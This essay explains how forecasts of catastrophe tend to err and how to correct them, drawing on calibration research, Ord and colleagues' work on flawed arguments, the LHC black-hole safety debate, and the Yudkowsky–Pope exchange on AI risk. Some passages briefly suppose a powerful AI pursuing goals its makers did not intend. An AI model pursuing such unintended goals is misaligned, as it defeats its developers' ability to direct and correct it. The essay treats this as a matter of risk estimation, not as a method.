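# The direction of error in forecasts of catastrophe, and how to adjust for it

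## What does it mean for a forecast to be wrong in a particular direction?

A forecast of catastrophe is an estimate of how likely a disaster is, usually within a stated period. Examples include the chance of a reactor meltdown in the next forty years or of an asteroid impact this century. Engineers, epidemiologists, climate scientists, economists and people who study artificial intelligence all make such forecasts. Because the events are rare, and some have never happened, forecasters can seldom rely on counting past cases. Most use a model instead, meaning any set of assumptions that leads from what they know to a probability, whether it is a large computer simulation or a page of reasoning.

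People who distrust a frightening forecast often point out that the model behind it is unreliable and conclude that the danger is smaller than predicted, while people who distrust a reassuring forecast use the same point to conclude that the danger is larger. Either group may be right in a given case, but "the model may be wrong" cannot be the whole argument for both conclusions. To judge between them, we need to know what it would look like for forecasts to err in one direction.

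### Calibration

A single outcome can't show a probability forecast to be wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. If an engineer gives a dam a 10% chance of failing within fifty years and it fails, the forecast may still have been good, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If the dam stands, that proves little either, because the outcome is also consistent with a forecast of 2% or 30%.

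A large number of forecasts can. Take 100 separate events, each of which a forecaster put at 10%, and count how many happen.

| Events that happen, out of 100 put at 10% | What the count suggests | Chance of a count at least this far out if 10% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The forecasts were too high | About 2% |
| 10 | The forecasts matched the world | – |
| 20 | The forecasts were too low | About 0.2% |

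Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. In *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002) call it overprediction when all of someone's probabilities are higher than the corresponding frequencies, and underprediction when all are lower. These are the simplest ways forecasts can be wrong in a particular direction.

In *Calibration of a thousand predictions*, Katja Grace checked her predictions about her own life. Things she gave herself a 40% chance of doing happened far less than 40% of the time. No single prediction could have shown that she was overestimating. She also noticed that predicting your own behavior can change it, because if you like being right, you have a reason not to do what you called unlikely. Public warnings have a similar problem when people act on them and the disaster doesn't happen.

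It is much harder to find the direction of error by counting outcomes when the forecasts are of catastrophes. Suppose 50 independent possible disasters are each given a 1% chance, and none happens. The probability of seeing no disasters is 61% if 1% was right for each, 95% if the true figure was 0.1%, and still 22% if it was 3%, which would mean every forecast was too low by a factor of three. The absence of disasters therefore does little to distinguish the three cases.

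A forecaster can also have a poor record despite reasoning well, because the evidence was misleading. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong past judgments were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. A correction to the next forecast should be based on how wrong the past ones were, whether or not they were rational.

The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened. If one dam in a thousand has failed per decade, a forecaster starts with that rate for a particular dam, then adjusts it for details such as cracks or a new spillway.

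The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% about −2, 0.1% about −3 and 99% about +2. Log-odds make differences between small probabilities easier to see. Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than a percentage point, but their log-odds differ by about 1, which reflects that one danger is ten times as likely as the other.

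The apparent direction of an error can depend on the scale used. Suppose a forecaster puts each risk in a class at 1%, when half of them have a true probability of 0.1% and half 3%. The true probabilities average 1.55%, which makes the forecasts too low. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 0.55%, which would make them too high. Calibration is measured by counting events, so the average probability is the relevant one, as it is for any calculation of expected deaths or losses.

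### Three things called overconfidence

The best-known claim about the direction of human error is that people, including experts, are overconfident. Psychologists have used the word for different failings. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates them with examples from a ten-question quiz.

A student who thinks she got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated her score. If she thinks she had the best score in the class, but half the class beat her, she has overrated herself relative to others, which Moore and Healy call overplacement. Overprecision is being too sure of an answer, whatever the answer is. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and a range they are 90% certain contains the true value. These ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

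People can be overprecise without having a high opinion of themselves. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five. If 20 of them scored above five, the students as a group were too certain that they had done badly.

The distinction matters for disasters because each failing affects the forecast differently. An engineer who overestimates the reliability of a valve underestimates the chance of an accident. A campaigner who overestimates the chance of an accident errs in the other direction. Someone who overestimates only their own forecasting skill may err in either direction or not at all.

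Overprecision produces probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Suppose that, over an overprecise expert's long record, events given a 1% chance happened 3% of the time and events given a 99% chance happened 97% of the time. Correcting this means raising the low forecasts and lowering the high ones. So the claim that experts are overconfident is not by itself a reason to raise or lower an estimate of disaster, because the direction of the adjustment depends on whether the estimate was low or high.

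The base rate can change which way an overconfident forecast should be corrected. Suppose a type of accident strikes one plant in 100,000 each year, and an inspector who has found some alarming corrosion puts the risk at a particular plant at 1%. If the inspector is too sure of what the corrosion means, the estimate is a thousand times the base rate on weak grounds, and it should fall even though it is already close to zero. The correction should move it towards what the inspector would have believed after giving the corrosion less weight.

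Forecasters can also err by giving probabilities too close to 50%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes how this happens. When the true probability is near 0, errors have little room below it and plenty above, so estimates drift towards 50%. Low probabilities then come out too high and high ones too low, the reverse of what overprecision does. We can't tell from the word "overconfidence" which effect is stronger for rare disasters, so this has to be tested by experiment.

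### Errors inside a model and errors of the model

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, plausibly attributes overprecision to a failure to consider all the ways one could be wrong. Forecasters who use formal models account for some of those ways, often with great care, and it is easy to assume that they have accounted for all of them.

Astronomers tracking an asteroid that will pass near Earth know its position, speed and mass only roughly. Uncertainty about the values to put into a model is called parameter uncertainty. Astronomers can estimate its effect by running the model thousands of times with different plausible values and reporting the spread of results. But they may also have left out the pull of another planet, or treated a pile of rubble as a solid lump. Those are flaws in the model's structure, and running the model more times won't expose them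 because every run repeats them.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that even this division is too crude, because it omits arithmetic mistakes and failures of the background theory. In its broad sense, model error is any flaw in the structure, theory or calculation behind an estimate, as opposed to a wrong input.

They argue more broadly that when a risk report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives a within-model estimate, which is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs an all-things-considered estimate, which also allows for the chance that the argument is unsound. This allowance will nearly always raise very low within-model estimates and lower very high ones.

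Some forecasters now publish both kinds of estimate. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, estimates dates by running a model many times with different parameter values, to account for uncertainty about those values. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the model's median date for the full automation of coding, meaning the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened, was late 2030. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved that date to mid-2032, mainly because of "unknown model limitations and mistakes", but also because training data might run short.

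For a later milestone, AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work, Lifland moved the model's date the other way. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the all-things-considered median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Lifland therefore moved one of the model's dates later and another earlier, in each case because of what Lifland thought the model had missed.

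Those dates are no longer current. By *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had moved its medians earlier by roughly a year and a half or more, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than it had expected. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a further update, whose title puts an "intelligence explosion", or runaway improvement of AI by AI, in 2027. The allowance for unknown mistakes had moved the coding date later, but the evidence then moved it earlier. One reversal doesn't show that the allowance was unreasonable, just as one dam failure doesn't refute a forecast that gave it a 10% chance.

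### Why a known bias should already be gone

If a forecaster can say today which way a forecast is wrong, an obvious reply is to ask why they have not changed it. Probability theory makes the reply precise. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this disaster will happen", and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

The left side is the forecaster's current probability. The right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster would hold after seeing the evidence or failing to see it, each weighted by the chance of that outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007); its general form is the law of total expectation. He illustrates it with a complaint from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches.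 Spee complained that the courts took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of witchcraft. If one of those observations raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it. Likewise, an analyst who would treat a near miss at a plant as a sign of danger must treat years without one as some sign of safety.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stresses in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that the rule fixes the average of one's future beliefs but not their likely direction. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should also be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make them more confident. They have a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point of confidence and a 1% chance of losing 99, so the expected change is zero.

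Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate today must then be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10%, or 42%. Now suppose the danger still feels abstract to them, and they guess 20% for the "scary smart" case instead of 50%. Their overall estimate falls to 18%. If seeing the real system would in fact raise that guess to 50%, then 18% is too low by 24 points, and they could have found that out without waiting for GPT-6.

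He says he made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, which implied that in a world with such machines he would be 92% confident of survival. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

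A forecaster should never think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would bring their expected future estimate to at least 2%, when it should equal their current 1%. Carlsmith should therefore have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to double. He allows that new evidence may have justified the increase, but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case he should say "oops" rather than keep the old number for consistency.

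The argument assumes that the later self will judge better. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they are on the plane. That person should not raise today's estimate to match.

A run of changes in one direction does not prove bias either. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign will appear and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that a sign will appear and the risk will fall to zero. These outcomes average to 8%, so the passenger has no reason to change the estimate now, even though it will probably rise.

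This makes real shifts of opinion hard for outsiders to interpret. In November 2026, after a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, many people moved their forecasts for powerful AI earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that many of these changes looked like people making up for an earlier failure to update. That may well be true of some of them, but showing it for any one person would require knowing what they had expected the report to contain, and few people write that down.

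The rule also limits which estimates a forecaster can call too low or too high. Suppose a forecaster learns that 3% of the events they used to put at 1% have happened. The next time their reasoning arrives at 1%, they should announce 3%, which is no longer too low. Nobody can coherently believe that their own best estimate, given everything they know, is too low on average, because that belief would be a reason to raise it. They can believe it about a model's output, a first guess, or a figure published by someone who has not made the correction. A reader who wants to adjust a published figure therefore has to find out whether its author already did. Lifland's estimate of mid-2032 already allows for unknown mistakes in the model, so adding a year and a half for them would count the same doubt twice.

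## What happens to a probability when the argument behind it may be flawed?

A safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives a within-model estimate, and Ord and colleagues offer a formula for turning it into an all-things-considered one. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

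The report gives only P(X|A), the one-in-a-billion figure. Its readers have to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, P(not A), and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case, P(X|not A). We can call P(X|not A) the fallback probability, because it is the probability someone would assign to the catastrophe after learning that the argument was flawed.

In the paper's main example, the argument looks very solid, so Ord and his co-authors put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put its chance in that case at one in a thousand too. The first term of the formula is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much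 more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion chance event.

The report's own number has almost no effect on that answer. If it had been one in a trillion, or zero, the total would still be about one in a million. Small doubts change a forecast in the middle of the range much less. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles an estimate of 0.001%, but raises an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

### How often arguments fail

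An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Theory here means general background knowledge, such as the laws of heat flow. A model applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations get a number out of the model. If slips in calculation are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

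"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's physics, for example, is not exactly true but is adequate for many problems. If each of the three factors is 99%, the argument as a whole has about a 3% chance of failing.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He worked from the rate at which the planet loses heat and got 20 to 40 million years, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

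A well-known model failure occurred in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood the nuclear physics involved, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Ord and colleagues find the case telling because the physicists were doing a serious experiment they knew was dangerous.

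Sandberg's blog post *Don't Worry* describes another failure. A 1940 article in *Scientific American* reassured readers that uranium would not blow up New York, because the chain reaction in a French experiment had died out. That was true of the experiment, but engineers later changed the conditions by slowing the neutrons or using a different isotope.

Famous failures don't show how common failure is. Los Alamos physicists also concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that conclusion has held up. Ord and his co-authors look to retractions for an error rate. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Other studies found wrong doses in about 1–2% of hospital drug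 administrations, and mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and his co-authors infer from the hospital figures that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, who have more time to check their work than hospital staff do.

These rates, from studies published between 2004 and 2008, make it unbelievable that the chance of a flaw is only one in a billion. They don't establish the chance for any particular report. Physics may have fewer errors than medicine, and a report on the end of the world gets more checking than an ordinary paper, but many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction.

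### Which way doubt moves an estimate

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument can make an estimate too high as easily as too low, so doubt about the argument may leave the estimate where it was. But when P(X|A) is extremely small, doubt pushes the total probability up, because practically any fallback estimate will be higher, and when P(X|A) is extremely close to 1, doubt pushes the total down.

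Rearranging the formula gives the general rule:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(not A) × [P(X|not A) − P(X|A)].

The term in square brackets is the gap between the fallback and the original estimate. Doubt moves the estimate towards the fallback by a fraction of that gap equal to the chance of a flaw. The estimate moves towards 50% only if the fallback lies in that direction.

Suppose a model gives a new dam a 30% chance of overflowing in its first decade, and there is a 30% chance that the model is flawed. If most similar dams nearby have overflowed, the probability to fall back on if the model is flawed might be 70%, which raises the overall estimate to 42%. If hardly any have, the fallback might be 5%, which lowers the estimate to 22.5%, further from 50% than the original 30%.

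| Case | Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring safety report | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 in a million |
| Dam, others nearby overflowed | 30% | 30% | 70% | 42% |
| Dam, others nearby held | 30% | 30% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Near-certain disaster | 99% | 10% | 40% | 93.1% |

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) reaches the same view using an invented election. A model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and a reader knows nothing else about the race. Programmers leave bugs in software, and staff put numbers beside the wrong candidate, far more often than once in a billion times. Alexander argues that without the model the reader would have said 50%, and that only good information can justify moving far from that. If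 the information turns out to be bad, the reader goes back towards 50%, even though a bug might have hidden an even stronger lead.

In this example 50% is the fallback because it was the starting point. Alexander's lottery example has a different one. Bob is one of a billion players, so his chance of winning is one in a billion. Someone may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or it may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback is also one in a billion, and doubt changes nothing. (Alexander adds that the organisers might declare everybody a winner and split the prize. If the chance of that is above one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's hopes.)

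So a small probability estimate isn't always too low. The inspector alarmed by corrosion at a plant estimated 1%, but the fallback, if the argument was flawed, was close to the base rate, which was far lower. Doubt about the argument therefore lowers the estimate.

Doubt about an argument can raise a very small estimate far more than it can lower it. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed. Doubt lowers the estimate most when the fallback, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is zero, and even then the estimate falls by only a thousandth. A fallback of 0.1% raises it about a thousandfold, to about one in a million. The fallback can be this high even if most possible flaws are harmless. For example, if 99 in 100 would leave no danger and the other one would leave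 a 10% danger, the fallback is their average, 0.1%.

Alexander's worst case of a person ignoring the chance that their argument is flawed is a creationist who put the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10 to the power 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well have been right for proteins falling into place at random, but the creationist allowed no chance that life could have begun in some other way without a creator.

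### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, critics feared that it would make a black hole that would consume the Earth.

The physicists' reasons for dismissing that fear changed several times, as Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists had predicted but never confirmed by experiment. In 2004 a leading physicist questioned the theory behind Hawking radiation, and CERN commissioned more work.

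A simpler argument for safety was that cosmic rays with more energy than the LHC can produce have been hitting the Earth and Moon for billions of years, and both are still here. Some of the people Alexander was answering had used this to put the chance of disaster as low as 1 in 10^25. But the argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast enough to fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a head-on collision might stay. Alexander points out that someone who gives an argument a 99% chance of being sound can use it to reduce their probability of disaster by a factor of about a hundred at most, however small a probability the argument gives.

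In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a three-part argument that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they don't decay, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would not have passed harmlessly through the Earth. If they are both stable and neutral, then either they grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's natural lifetime, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs, dense dead stars that astronomers still observe. CERN's safety panel relied heavily on this work, and CERN's *Safety of the LHC* reports the panel's conclusion that the collisions present no danger.

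Ord and colleagues praise the layering because each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But full independence is hard to get, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single mistake that undermines all three would raise the chance of total failure to about one in a thousand. The first two layers both depend on current theories of how black holes behave, so they could easily fail together. The white dwarf argument adds more because it brings in evidence from astronomy.

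They still thought the safety case incomplete. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case is only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without an argument, but stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

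Physicists had calculated that an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, posed a risk of catastrophe of less than 2 in a billion per year. The calculation took around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom did notice a flaw, after the machine had been running for five years. Even without a flaw, a bound of 2 in a billion per year, multiplied by 6.5 billion people, allows up to 13 expected deaths a year. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2004) argued that the collider's risk bounds were not small, given what was at stake.

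Ord and colleagues showed that the published safety arguments for the LHC could not support as much confidence as people were placing in them. They had found no new way for a collider to destroy the Earth, but their work is easy to misread as a claim that the LHC was dangerous. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, they concluded that its risks were larger than the official estimates. Sandberg gave a description that fits the paper better when he objected to a similar reading on Wikipedia's *Talk:Safety of high-energy particle collision experiments*. He wrote that they were criticising the risk assessment, not arguing that there was a relevant risk.

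Opponents of CERN's collider sued over its safety in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and the European Court of Human Rights, but no court had ruled on the merits by February 2010, according to *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010). CERN's treaties made it immune in Switzerland, and the judge in Hawaii ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction. John Ellis, a member of CERN's safety panel, told Cartlidge that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", because each new worry could be answered with the cosmic-ray argument. Kent wanted independent experts to assess such machines before anyone built them.

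The collider ran for years before CERN shut it down for a planned upgrade, as Ware (2026) reported in *CERN shuts down Large Hadron Collider until 2030*. The Earth's survival doesn't settle who was right about the probability. Even if the chance of disaster had been as high as one in a thousand, survival would have been 99.9% likely, and a disaster would have left nobody to record it. In one scenario that Johnson takes from Giddings and Mangano, a black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the planet, so the white dwarfs are better evidence about that scenario than the years of safe running.

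### The fallback is a guess

Retractions and hospital charts give some idea of how often arguments fail, but there is no comparable record for estimating how likely the Earth is to be destroyed if a physics paper's safety argument is wrong. The total risk depends heavily on that probability. In the earlier example, a report put the risk at one in a billion and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is 10%, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. If it is one in a million, the total is about 2 in a billion, and the possible flaw hardly matters.

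The guesses for P(not A) and P(X|not A) also have to refer to the same kind of flaw. If P(not A) covers every mistake serious enough for a retraction, then P(X|not A) has to be an average over all those mistakes, most of which would leave the collider as safe as before. Multiplying the chance of any flaw by the danger from the worst flaw overstates the risk. Johnson applies borrowed error rates of one in ten and one in a hundred to the LHC's safety case, but he uses them as a ceiling on the risk, and he notes that a mistaken assessment would not make the collider dangerous. The ceiling is valid because P(X|not A) can't exceed 100%, though the true risk could still be zero.

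When the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) posted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, readers quickly saw that the method relies on probabilities that are hard to estimate. A commenter called Rob Adams invented the theory of the "pencilet", in which dropping a pencil fast enough turns all the matter in the universe into pencil. He allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists' arguments against this are wrong, and a 10% chance that pencilets are real if so. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths among 6 billion people (Adams wrote "millions"). Another commenter complained that both unknown terms are nearly impossible to determine. A third thought that multiplying unknowable probabilities could produce only uninformative answers, and that risks we have data on, like asteroid strikes, don't belong in the same discussion.

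Ord and colleagues had anticipated the pencil example. They reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses cancel. This works for pencils but less well as a general test, because people disagree about which mechanisms are plausible and what might balance them. One of Schneier's commenters suggested, for example, that *not* running the LHC could lead to extinction if humanity later needed the physics it would have discovered. The collider differs from the pencil because physicists had published theories in which colliders make black holes. Adams got an alarming result by giving pencilets a fallback probability of 10%, with no reason for that figure.

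In *Advancing Certainty*, the blogger komponisto goes further and argues that doubt about a model needs reasons as much as confidence does. On this view, Kelvin's mistake should count for less against a modern calculation because scientists now know why he was wrong. komponisto also thinks that taking an unsupported hypothesis seriously is a greater danger than overconfidence. The complaint is fair against fallbacks like Adams's but weaker against P(not A), because correcting Kelvin's mistake does not remove mistakes that nobody has found yet, and the record of past errors is a reason to expect some.

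Giving a doubtful fallback little weight in an average doesn't help much. The paper applies its method to itself, supposing a 90% chance that it is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. The paper offers this as evidence that its conclusion is robust, but the same reasoning would make the pencilet robust too, because a tenth of an absurdly high number can still be high.

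Sandberg later described the same trap on his blog, using demons as the example. An unbeliever starts with a tiny probability that someone could summon a demon army and end the world. Many people believe in demons and might know something the unbeliever doesn't, so the unbeliever moves 1% of the way towards their view and ends up at about 1%, high enough to call for an investigation. To lower the estimate again, the unbeliever needs evidence about demons, just as the white dwarfs provided evidence about black holes.

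## If the model predicting a disaster is mistaken, does the disaster become less likely?

Doubt about an argument usually lowers a probability estimate close to 100% and raises one close to zero. Yet some of the people most pessimistic about artificial intelligence take little comfort from the possibility that they are wrong.

A mistake in a model that predicts disaster doesn't necessarily make the disaster less likely. On the podcast Bankless in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expects AI far more capable than people to kill everyone, because nobody knows how to make it pursue what its makers intend. When the hosts asked what a good outcome would look like, he said it would look like him being wrong. He was sure he was wrong about something, but people would survive only if his mistake had made the problem look harder than it is, and he didn't expect that kind of mistake. Someone building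 a rocket for the first time could easily be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the error made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

This is clearly true of rockets. A builder chooses the fuel load, tank thickness and flight path because calculations suggest that they will work together. If a calculation is wrong, the design suits conditions that the rocket won't meet, and there are many more ways for a mismatch to ruin a flight than to improve it. The builder has also picked the design that looked best on paper, and it may have looked best partly because the calculations missed its faults. The builder's forecast of success will therefore tend to be too high. The rule about fallbacks leads to the same conclusion, since fuel and metal without a sound design almost never reach orbit.

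But Yudkowsky was not forecasting success.

### The critic and the builder

Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, replied that the comparison put Yudkowsky in the wrong role. Pope is an alignment researcher whose own estimate of doom was then around 5%. He imagines an engineer who gives reasons why a rocket will fly, and an outside commentator who gives different reasons why it is bound to fail. Finding that the engineer is wrong about something should make us less confident that the rocket will fly, but finding that the commentator is wrong about how rockets work should make us more confident. Pope sees Yudkowsky as the commentator, so he argues that finding Yudkowsky wrong should, on average, make us more hopeful.

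Pope could think of only one position that would make sense of Yudkowsky's remark. Suppose someone believed, before looking at any evidence, that humanity had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving AI, and then found enough good news to raise it to one in 10,000. That person should become gloomier on learning that some of their reasoning was wrong, because they would have to move back toward their original, lower estimate. But nothing else Yudkowsky had said suggested that he reached his view this way, and he usually talks as though most of what he knows about AI is bad news.

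The remark can also be read as being about the optimists, and Pope accepts that reading, though he dislikes the comparison with rockets. People who think alignment will be easy should worry more when they discover they are wrong about something. A commenter on Pope's essay reconstructed the argument similarly: problems are commonly harder than people think, which would make Yudkowsky right, and rarely easier, which would make him wrong. But the commenter found it strange to count Yudkowsky among these "people", because it isn't rare for outside observers to overestimate how hard something is. The rocket argument is a good reason to distrust the builders' confidence, but it doesn't show that the critic's confidence is justified.

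Yudkowsky had said that he was certainly wrong about something, so his estimate should already allow for that. Pope's reply applies to the estimate you would get by taking Yudkowsky's arguments at face value, and to any discovery that a particular argument is wrong.

The reply establishes the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose the commentator has found four faults in the rocket, each with an independent 90% chance of destroying it. The rocket then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful flight. If one of the faults turns out not to exist, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times better, but the rocket will still almost certainly fail. If instead all four supposed faults came from one false belief, such as thinking that the casing is aluminium when it is steel, correcting that belief would remove them all.

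### Overlooked problems and overlooked solutions

Another commenter on Pope's essay disliked the rocket analogy for a different reason. To judge in advance how hard it is to build a spaceship, you have to think of both the problems that may come up and ways to solve them. Someone who realises that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship, but doesn't foresee the invention of heat-resistant tiles, will be too pessimistic. The commenter saw nothing unusual in that kind of error.

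Someone answered that Yudkowsky was talking about solving a problem by accident. Edison was unlikely to end up with a tungsten filament in his light bulb without thinking hard about filaments, and the switch to tungsten took decades. This is a fair point about a builder whose rocket is already on the launch pad. But the interview was about whether anyone would solve alignment at all, including by working on it.

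A forecaster may be wrong about how hard a problem is or about what solutions exist, and these mistakes tend to bias the forecast in opposite directions. A builder's plan is mostly a set of solutions, so it will mostly leave out problems that nobody foresaw, while a critic's case is mostly a set of problems and is more likely to leave out solutions that nobody has thought of yet. We can't tell from this which omission is larger. A solution also has to be found and used in time, so an overlooked solution is a weaker reason for hope when the deadline is close.

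Pope gives an example of Yudkowsky overrating a difficulty. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that complicated new ideas in machine learning would work on the first try. He assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training AI to make images, had not, but according to their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, they worked in less than 24 hours. An opponent picked this single example, so it can't show that Yudkowsky usually overrates difficulty. It is also much easier to see whether a program makes good pictures than whether it will be trustworthy once it has power.

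Pope doubts that rockets are a good guide to machine learning. A rocket is liable to explode if you double the size of its fuel tank, but researchers can often double the size of a neural network, change nothing else, and it still works. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network also does little harm, whereas a rocket wouldn't fly if you swapped its fuel tank with one of its fins. These differences are good reasons to think that many mistakes in building a capable system are harmless. They are less reassuring about mistakes in the system's goals, because a network that still works after such changes could be just as robust in pursuing something its makers didn't want.

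### When there is only one try

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an essay about projects in which a bad enough failure rules out a second attempt. Two of its main examples are NASA missions to Mars.

The Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. NASA's engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio so that they could fix such problems. In November 1982, by Yudkowsky's account, they sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive any corrections, including one for this mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that a means of fixing errors can itself break, so even a spacecraft with a radio link is harder to repair than a car that a mechanic can walk over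 to.

The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that vapours from the fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA lost the spacecraft even though it had flown earlier probes, could test equipment on Earth in a vacuum and understood the physics very well.

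In both cases the builders were confident and something they had overlooked did harm, as we would expect from the rocket argument. But Yudkowsky chose two failures, and he grants that probes built with NASA's methods succeed more often than not, even though the engineers get only one try at each.

A project with only one try has no chance to learn from failure. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one will work, while a single attempt gives 20%. An industry may have an excellent record with new inventions mainly because it could fail at first and try again. If we used that record as the fallback for a project with one try, we would be too optimistic. We would instead need to know how often first attempts succeed, which is usually harder to find.

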